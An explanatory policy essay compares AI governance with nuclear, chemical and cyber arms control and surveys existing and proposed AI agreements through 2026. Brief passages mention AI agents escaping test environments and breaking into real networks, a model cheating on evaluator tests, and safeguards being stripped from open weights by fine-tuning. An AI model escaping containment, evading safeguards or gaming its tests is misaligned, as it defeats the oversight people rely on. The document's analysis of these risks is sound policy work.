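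Other members have gone ahead without Russia. France, Germany, the Netherlands and several other EU countries wrote national lists of new technologies to control, but the lists differed, so the European Commission tried to bring them together in 2025. EU law lets the Commission update the EU's common control list to reflect member states' commitments in international groups. Covington's *The EU's strategic use of sanctions and export controls in 2026* (2026) explains that the Commission treated the blocked Wassenaar proposals as such commitments, an approach sometimes called "Wassenaar minus one". The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the Commission used this approach again in its September 2026 update, which added some chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips.

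The vetoes have therefore delayed the controls more than prevented them, but exporters now face different rules in different countries. The new controls do not bind Russia or China, so a buyer whom Europe refuses may be able to buy there.

### Eleven voluntary norms

Neither criminal law nor export control limits what governments do with their own hackers. Since 2004, several UN groups have discussed this. One of them, with experts from twenty countries including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms in 2015. UNIDIR (2026) calls that group's negotiations the most influential of their kind. The General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on all members to follow it.

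Under the norms, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations. It should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in violation of international law, or attack its computer emergency teams. It should help other states under attack when they ask, and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. The norms are voluntary, and the report says they do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows.

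About six months after the experts finished, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The United States and its allies blamed Russian military intelligence for both attacks, which Russia denies. If they are right, a government that had helped to write the norms ignored them within months. The norms may have restrained other governments, but it is hard to count attacks that did not happen. The norms also give governments an agreed standard to cite when accusing others.

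The UN groups were temporary, but in July 2025 the last of them agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It is the UN's first permanent body on the subject (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). It held its first full meeting in July 2026, and its smaller working groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. The Global Mechanism will meet every year and review its work every five years.

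Governments still disagree about whether they need new law. Russia called for legally binding agreements at the July meeting, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Western governments mostly argue that existing law applies and that states should follow it. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, found that only 37 states have published their views on how it applies. The Mechanism also depends on consensus, which Global Partners Digital (2026) fears could cause the same frustrations as in the previous group. If one state objects to an outside organisation, all the members have to agree before it can take part, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

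### The US–China understanding of 2015

In September 2015 the United States and China made a narrower agreement. American officials had for years accused Chinese hackers, many of them soldiers, of stealing designs and business plans for Chinese companies. Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a hotline, but did not arrange any way to verify compliance.

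Intrusions from China did fall. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported on 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of active break-ins had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline was well under way by mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so their understanding can't have caused all of it.

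American pressure may explain why the hacking had already declined before the understanding. Another security company, Mandiant, publicly identified a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013. The US government charged five Chinese officers in 2014 and was preparing sanctions just before Xi's visit in 2015. On this view, the same pressure also helped bring about the understanding.

Changes within China could also explain much of the decline. Xi was reorganising the army and fighting corruption, and both made it harder for soldiers to hack companies for private profit. Some of the hacking seems to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilful and harder to detect. If so, FireEye's figures exaggerate the decline. The figures also cover only the break-ins that FireEye could see.

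Compliance was doubtful from the start. The security company CrowdStrike said that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into an American company the day after the announcement, and into several others over the following weeks. In 2018 the United States accused China of breaking its promise and charged two men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. China denied it. Pressure and Chinese reforms probably reduced the most careless hacking for a few years. The understanding probably helped somewhat by giving both governments a clear rule, but there is little sign that it changed what the Chinese government wanted to steal.

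### Attribution in place of inspection

Accounting like the IAEA's for nuclear material would not detect the copying of a secret hacking tool, because the original stays in place. In April 2017 an anonymous group published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. Less than a month later, ransomware called WannaCry used one of them to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, which had not needed to build or buy the tool. Export controls are therefore more useful against a company that sells and maintains spyware than against code that has already leaked.

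Private companies also own most of the computers and networks, and police often have to get evidence from these companies. Even the internet's domain name system is coordinated by a private non-profit, ICANN. Much of the public evidence about the 2015 understanding came from firms that sell protection against hackers. These firms have expertise, but they also gain customers when people worry about attacks.

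Governments judge compliance mainly by attribution, which means identifying who carried out an attack. Investigators compare the code with code from earlier attacks, trace the servers and look for mistakes, such as a reused password. Intelligence agencies may have stronger evidence but are often reluctant to publish it because that could reveal their sources. Attackers can also plant false clues. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea, but researchers found they were forged, and the United States later charged Russian military officers over the attack.

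Investigators can begin to attribute an attack only after somebody has noticed it. If they find no break-ins, that is much weaker evidence that a state is keeping its promise than when IAEA inspectors find every seal intact, because the hackers may have become better at hiding.

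## How far does AI resemble the technologies already under treaty?

AI is software, and no major agreement on software has inspectors. But in 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both suggested an international agency for AI similar to the IAEA. Critics replied that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for this to work. The two sides disagree partly because the comparison can mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, that governments could control it in the same way, or that the diplomacy would follow the same course. Any of these could be true without the others. Smallpox, for example, could kill millions of people, but inspectors could not control it by weighing stocks of it, as they do with nuclear material.

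### How scholars use nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with four problems: how to handle a powerful technology in its early years, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without studying a nuclear case or recommending anything, so the sample probably leans towards scholars who find the comparison useful.

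Even in this group, few authors want to copy a nuclear institution. Most discussions of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Hatz finds that scholars use nuclear history in three other ways:

- **Borrowing concepts:** Under mutual assured destruction, two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, adapt this to "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which no state tries to dominate AI because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.
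- **Avoiding mistakes:** Soviet spies penetrated the wartime American bomb project despite its heavy security. The researcher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind.
- **Widening the options:** Governments seriously discussed international ownership of nuclear technology in 1946, so equally radical proposals for AI deserve a hearing.

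None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely, and Hatz argues that critics who list the differences overlook this. That is a fair defence of the scholars, but politicians who call for an IAEA for AI usually want something like the IAEA, and the differences matter a great deal to that proposal.

### Is AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons?

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent AI researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fujimoto and Benz rely on nuclear precedents in their work on military AI because they think it poses risks on a comparable scale.

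CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from a security research centre at Stanford University, calls it misleading to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It suggests that a closer parallel is nuclear winter, the slower global cooling that might follow a nuclear war. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, points out that people could describe nuclear catastrophe concretely because they had seen Hiroshima and could estimate what hundreds or thousands of warheads would do. Scenarios of AI catastrophe were much less detailed.

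Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI isn't a weapon and that its military value depends on how good it is. Even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while an outdated AI model gives it little advantage. They accept that this could change if a future system gave its creator a lasting lead. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, accuses both the US and Chinese governments of a "category error" in treating AI as a class of weapons.

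Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that tests of new models will gradually show how dangerous they are, for example by measuring how much a model helps someone plan a biological or cyber attack. Such tests would help, but they can only measure existing models, and evaluators have struggled to measure some of the newest.

The dispute over how dangerous AI is probably matters less for a treaty than either side suggests. Chemical weapons could never kill as many people as nuclear weapons, but the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors wider rights of access than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Governments need to fear a technology enough to accept limits on it, and they also need something they can limit.

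### Could governments control it in the same way?

The case for nuclear-style control rests mainly on chips. A frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make, just as a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few countries can produce. According to Horowitz and Kahn, in mid-2025 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominated production of the most advanced chips and relied on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) estimated that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power. These two rival governments could therefore decide many of the rules between them, as the Americans and Soviets did when they drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

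Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, by tracking where they are and preventing smuggling. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This supports using compute as a rough measure of capability, but doesn't show at what level a model becomes dangerous. Belfield compares a training run to enriching uranium in centrifuges, because outsiders could monitor either while it is under way. If past trends continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would draw about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and a site drawing that much power would be hard to hide.

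Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Nuclear technology, they say, depends on finite raw materials concentrated in a few places. By contrast, smugglers have brought advanced chips into China despite American export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own.

A sharp contrast between nuclear technology and AI would be misleading. Many countries have uranium ore, but most lack an enrichment plant, much as they lack an advanced chip factory. Nuclear controls also leaked, as A. Q. Khan's network showed. In one respect smuggling is less serious for AI, because 8 kg of plutonium could be enough for a country's first bomb, whereas a few hundred chips would not be enough to train a frontier model.

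Better algorithms are a more serious problem for chip controls. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but the compute needed for a given AI capability has no known minimum of this kind, and developers keep reducing it. If they halved it every year, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 300 in five years, and a rule written for 10,000 chips would no longer cover it. Chip controls could still apply to the most advanced models of the day. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the compute used to train them has doubled about every six months. But the controls would only delay the spread of any particular capability, and Ansari warns that they depend on a concentration of chipmaking that may not last.

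### What changes once a model exists

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares compute with uranium and sets out the limits of the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors. Nuclear technology also has no equivalent to the release of a trained model's weights. A country that helps another build a bomb has to move equipment, material or experts, which intelligence agencies may notice. Anyone can download openly released weights and, as Klyman and Piliero note, cheaply remove the model's safeguards with a little more training.

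A comparison of AI with other technologies should therefore treat the chips that train a model separately from the weights that result.

| Property | Enriched uranium | Pathogens | Intrusion software | AI chips for training | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarcity of inputs** | High: few enrichment plants | Low: mostly ordinary laboratory equipment | Low: skilled people and ordinary computers | High: few advanced chip factories | Low once someone releases them |
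| **Detectability** | Medium: measurable, but secret plants can go unnoticed for years | Low: a small laboratory is enough | Very low before an attack | High for large data centres, low for single chips | Very low |
| **Ease of copying** | None | High: a sample can multiply within hours | Very high | None | Very high |
| **Civilian value** | Large but narrow, mainly electricity | Large, mainly medical research | Moderate, mainly security testing | Very large and broad | Very large and broad |
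| **Main owners** | States and closely regulated companies | Laboratories, public and private | Companies, governments and criminals | Companies | Companies, and anyone who downloads an open model |
| **Definition of harm** | Clear: enrichment level and quantity | Partial: depends on purpose and quantity | Partial: depends on the system owner's consent | Unclear: compute is only a proxy | Unclear: no agreed test |

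AI looks rather like uranium before and during training, but afterwards it looks much more like intrusion software, which governments have never managed to contain. An agreement based on nuclear treaties would therefore have to apply most of its controls before a model's weights leave the developer's computers. Governments have longer to act if the developer keeps the weights secure.

The table's last row is the hardest problem for AI. The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero say. They describe reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade as having no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses fuel from its power stations, and some research reactors have used highly enriched uranium. Still, an inspector can measure enrichment. Most power stations use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90%. An AI model has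 no comparable number. A model that can help a chemist design medicines may also help someone design a nerve agent, and its training compute will be the same in both cases.

### Private ownership

Governments built the first nuclear weapons. In 2023, by contrast, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn that AI companies can now alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules.

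Some of these companies use the nuclear comparison themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay that he expects AI to reshape policy as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics. The journalist Derek Thompson told Amodei's colleague Jack Clark that the analogy clearly implies private companies should not control AI. Clark replied that Anthropic had worked with the US nuclear security agency to test what AI models understood about nuclear technology, and that some matters should belong only to governments. Clark's example shows that a company and a government can cooperate, but his reply does not explain why a company should own the technology if the comparison holds.

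Private ownership does not rule out a treaty. The OPCW can inspect private chemical plants because member states' laws require their companies to cooperate. Klyman and Piliero suggest copying the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. But the chemical companies that supported inspections mostly wanted to keep their ordinary business separate from weapons. An AI company cannot separate the two so easily, because the model that worries governments may also be its main product.

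### The internet, encryption and genetic engineering

Vermeer compared AI with three technologies besides nuclear power and weapons, and found that the best model depends on the kind of AI. If an AI system is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, nuclear governance may be a useful model. AI that poses little risk could be governed like the internet. The US government paid for much of the internet's early research, then left most technical standards to engineers and companies.

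AI that is both dangerous and cheap is much harder to control. The United States faced a milder version of this problem with encryption, which protects data by scrambling it. For about two decades, it classified strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Determined foreign users obtained them anyway, and American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Some technical standards also allowed a deliberately weak "export-grade" version, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice in 2023. The National Academies criticized the restrictions in a 1996 report, and the government lifted most of them within a few years.

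Vermeer prefers the example of genetic engineering. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming the work. The pause held because the researchers were a small group who agreed on the risks. Consensus was weaker by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. In 2023, a prominent open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, but Vermeer notes that even many of its signers ignored it.

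The Asilomar precedent therefore only weakly supports voluntary restraint in AI. Vermeer also deliberately left biological weapons out of the comparison, so it provides no evidence of how a hostile government would behave. And one AI capability may pass through several of Vermeer's categories. It may be expensive at first, when only a few companies can produce it, and become cheap a few years later. Nuclear-style controls would then be useful mainly for giving governments time to prepare.

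### Two sceptics

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru (2026) that an IAEA for AI is unlikely and that verifying a comprehensive ban is technically "practically impossible". His reasons are that states may keep their most advanced work secret, and that AI has a huge number of users, spreads quickly and can be part of many different systems. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could police every use of AI. They are weaker objections to a narrow rule on training runs that need thousands of chips, because inspectors would not have to watch the users, although methods for checking chips are still immature. Secrecy would remain a problem, as it was for nuclear inspectors in Iraq.

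In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) is only partly sceptical of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. McNamara thinks that AI is easier to replicate and affects far more of society, so governments would struggle to agree on which dangers to tackle first. But stigma might still discourage particular uses of AI, as it has with nuclear weapons. McNamara also recommends a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps urging its rivals to match it. The EU might go first, because it puts less weight on military advantage and is already behind in AI. For the same reasons, its restraint might not persuade the United States or China to do much in return.

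### Would the diplomacy follow the same course?

Nuclear diplomacy looks more orderly now than it did at the time. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as the future of AI does today. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't mean that negotiations must fail.

The Hoover Institution (2026) compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control, though it sees little sign of an agreement between the United States and China. The comparison leaves out the superpowers' vulnerability to each other and their shared interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both conditions were in place. The earlier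 Baruch Plan failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. If they are right, China is unlikely to accept a limit on AI that would keep it permanently behind.

The National Institute for Public Policy expects China to slow other countries down with regulations that it would not obey itself, as it says the Soviet Union did in nuclear arms control. The Soviet and Russian record is more mixed. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, but that treaty had no inspectors. Under START I and New START, which did, neither side seems to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than it was allowed. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, whose inspections had ended in 2001. Distrust of China is therefore at least as strong a reason to include inspections in an AI treaty as it is to reject one.

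The pace of change is a bigger difference. McNamara points out that AI is changing much faster than nuclear weapons did, and that governments took about 25 years after the first bombs to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force. Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting what states do with AI, since such rules may last longer than limits on the technology. Their model is a US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. A similar agreement could require governments to notify one another of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs.

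Klyman and Piliero also want rivals to share safety technology, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about coded locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This may be difficult. Jeffrey Ding, also in Hatz's review, found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing its secrets.

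## Which international agreements on AI exist or are proposed?

Governments have agreed on one AI treaty, two United Nations bodies to study and discuss AI, and a channel between the United States and China for reporting incidents. None of them limits how powerful a model a company may train or gives inspectors access to a data centre. Some governments want to go further, as does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has drafted a treaty. The table compares the main designs.

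| Design | Main rule | Members | Institution | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Council of Europe convention** | AI must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | European states, the EU and some others | Conference of the parties | Budapest Convention |
| **UN panel and Global Dialogue** | None | All UN members | 40 experts and a regular meeting | UN climate panel |
| **US–China channel** | Talk about serious incidents | Two states | None | Cold War hotline |
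| **Norway and Finland's call** | Testing before release, shared incident reports | Open to all states | Possible body for standards and verification | IAEA |
| **Singapore's framework convention** | Principles first, details later | All UN members | Possible standards body | UN climate convention, IAEA |
| **MIRI's draft treaty** | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | All states, led by the United States and China | Agency with inspectors | Nuclear and chemical treaties |

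### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Council's 46 members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan. Parties must make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a government's software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, for example, that person should be able to find out enough about the decision to challenge it. Parties must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban particular uses. Each party supervises its own compliance and reports to a conference of the parties.

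The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU have signed the convention. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. The rules apply to public authorities, but for private companies each government can apply the same rules or choose other measures.

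This design suits the harms the negotiators had in mind, such as biased decisions and hidden surveillance, and it gives people a legal basis for complaints. It does little about the dangers that lead people to compare AI with nuclear weapons, because the convention excludes military AI systems entirely and its research exemption covers much of the work on a company's most capable model, which is usually unreleased.

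### Evidence and discussion at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research, which governments discuss at the Dialogue, but neither body can make rules.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the panel released a preliminary report there, with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also announced a fund for AI and a network to help countries build their own expertise. Hickok and colleagues call the UN a leading force in AI governance, but their organisation had proposed such a panel to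 the UN, so they are not neutral observers.

The obvious model for a scientific panel on AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988. Its first report, in 1990, gave governments a shared account of the science two years before they adopted the UN climate convention. An AI panel could do the same for the many countries with few experts of their own. But climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, whereas the companies that build frontier models hold much of the best evidence about them, and the panel cannot compel them to share it. Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster.

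### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use this term. Xinhua, China's state news agency, still wrote "artificial intelligence" in its announcement, *Urgent* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people.

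The channel grew out of a proposal by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A few days before the visit, he suggested to Chinese officials that each side alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government. American officials might prevent a crisis by calling within an hour, explaining what had happened and helping to stop the agent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline needs no inspectors, and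 both sides benefit even if they expect to compete for decades.

The main difficulty is that nobody has said publicly what the channel is for. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. The American company in the example might not report the escape to its own government, and Chinese officials might not believe the explanation or even answer the call. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular contact before an emergency, and that refusal is a good argument for it. The two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum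 on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

### What the November round produced

The next round of the dialogue was due in November, when Trump and Xi were to meet again at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Before then, Bessent expected the two sides to share AI testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

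On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he described this as one of the main achievements of the trip. The pledge extends one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent described the new pledge in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The second version is much weaker, since it would let a general order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that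 neither government has explained how the pledge would work. The pledge would also be very hard to verify, since a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't.

That same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military pledge. He may be right, because the Moscow hotline survived decades of the arms race. However, the two governments have so far discussed how to handle accidents and military use, but not the race to build more capable models.

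### Calls for a new institution

On 21 September 2026, while leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland published a joint statement on frontier models. They pointed to recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards during tests and breaking into real computer systems. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text, which makes three requests:

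- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- **Governments** should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region to get access to expertise.
- **UN members** should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

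The initial signatories were the president of the European Commission and the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign, although the statement remained open to others.

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold depends on what a model can do. States might meet, for example, when a test first shows that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such a rule is tied to the danger itself, so more efficient training methods would not make it obsolete. But somebody has to run the test, the company has to allow it, and the result has to be reliable. METR's difficulties with an OpenAI model that cheated on its tests show that results can be unreliable even when the company cooperates. The statement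 also does not commit states to do anything once they have met.

Its main weakness is that the companies with the most advanced models are mostly American or Chinese, and an institution could not inspect them without their governments' consent. The signatories do have some influence, because the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to produce chips, and no large AI company would willingly give up the European market. But the statement they signed only asks UN members to "explore" an idea, and using this influence against Washington would be a much bigger step.

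Singapore went a little further on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. The name resembles that of the UN climate convention. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, citing the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the world's radio frequencies and telephone networks. President Erdoğan of Türkiye similarly called for a common legal framework.

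Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to halt AI development, because the superpowers are rivals and companies with frontier models can make huge sums. He compared safeguards to the brakes and traffic lights that let people drive a fast car safely. Because the proposal would not halt development, it is easier for governments to accept than a ban. But they could join the convention, praise its principles and then spend years failing to agree on anything that constrains them. Countries adopted the climate convention in 1992 but did not set binding targets until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified.

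On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and safeguards to match those risks. He said that AI companies must also be accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He repeated an earlier request for talks on a binding treaty about weapons that select and attack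 targets on their own.

A year is very little time by the standards of arms control. The talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention lasted more than six years and failed. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor would have to finish the work. But governments have sometimes agreed quickly on a narrow subject after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of October a convention requiring states to notify one another of nuclear accidents was in force. A duty to report AI incidents therefore looks like the most realistic of Guterres's requests to achieve within a year.

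Britain did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish call at first, but it now has its own plan. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that nations should agree to keep AI under human control, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and makes political commitments, not law. The American government has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

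### MIRI's treaty against superintelligence

The most demanding proposal comes from researchers at MIRI, a nonprofit, who believe that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably escape human control and could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until developers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI models. A longer legal text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies a 2025 book with the same argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

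The central rule limits training compute:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer's government reports the run in advance, and the agency may monitor or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach the limit in a little over a day. The researchers chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop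 developers from steadily upgrading the models they already have.

To enforce the compute limits, governments would bring AI chips under supervision. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters and move them to declared facilities. The facilities would have to be easy to reach, for example within 12 hours of an international airport.

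The chip limit helps enforce the training ban because small, unmonitored clusters are too slow to reach the banned level quickly. Sixteen H100s running continuously at their full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and longer in practice. But they could pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the duty to report medium-sized runs depends partly on the honesty of the people who run these clusters.

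The treaty would also restrict research, because more efficient training methods would gradually weaken a limit on compute alone. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They expect to detect violations through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan. A chip cluster needs a building and a power supply, but a better training method may need only a few people and enough compute to test their idea. Countries have kept nuclear weapons designs secret to protect their own advantage, whereas this treaty would require them to suppress useful knowledge in an ordinary commercial science.

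The two versions give power to different states. In the draft treaty, a new International Superintelligence Agency has a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat, the same structure as the OPCW. The council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority vote without a veto. A majority must approve each challenge inspection, which makes inspections harder to obtain than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the council votes only on whether to stop one. Scher and colleagues instead propose a council that starts with only the United States and China and could add other members later. They argue that the agreement must follow the actual distribution of power, and that a small council can change the rules faster. The two superpowers would probably prefer this version, but other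 states would have even less say than they have in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's institutions.

The best argument for the treaty is that the risk from AI is higher than people should tolerate. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Societies spend heavily to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people, so on these numbers a halt would be reasonable even if it cost a great deal. The plan is also unusually complete, with a rule that can be checked by counting, declarations, inspections, a body to judge compliance, penalties and a quick way to change the limits.

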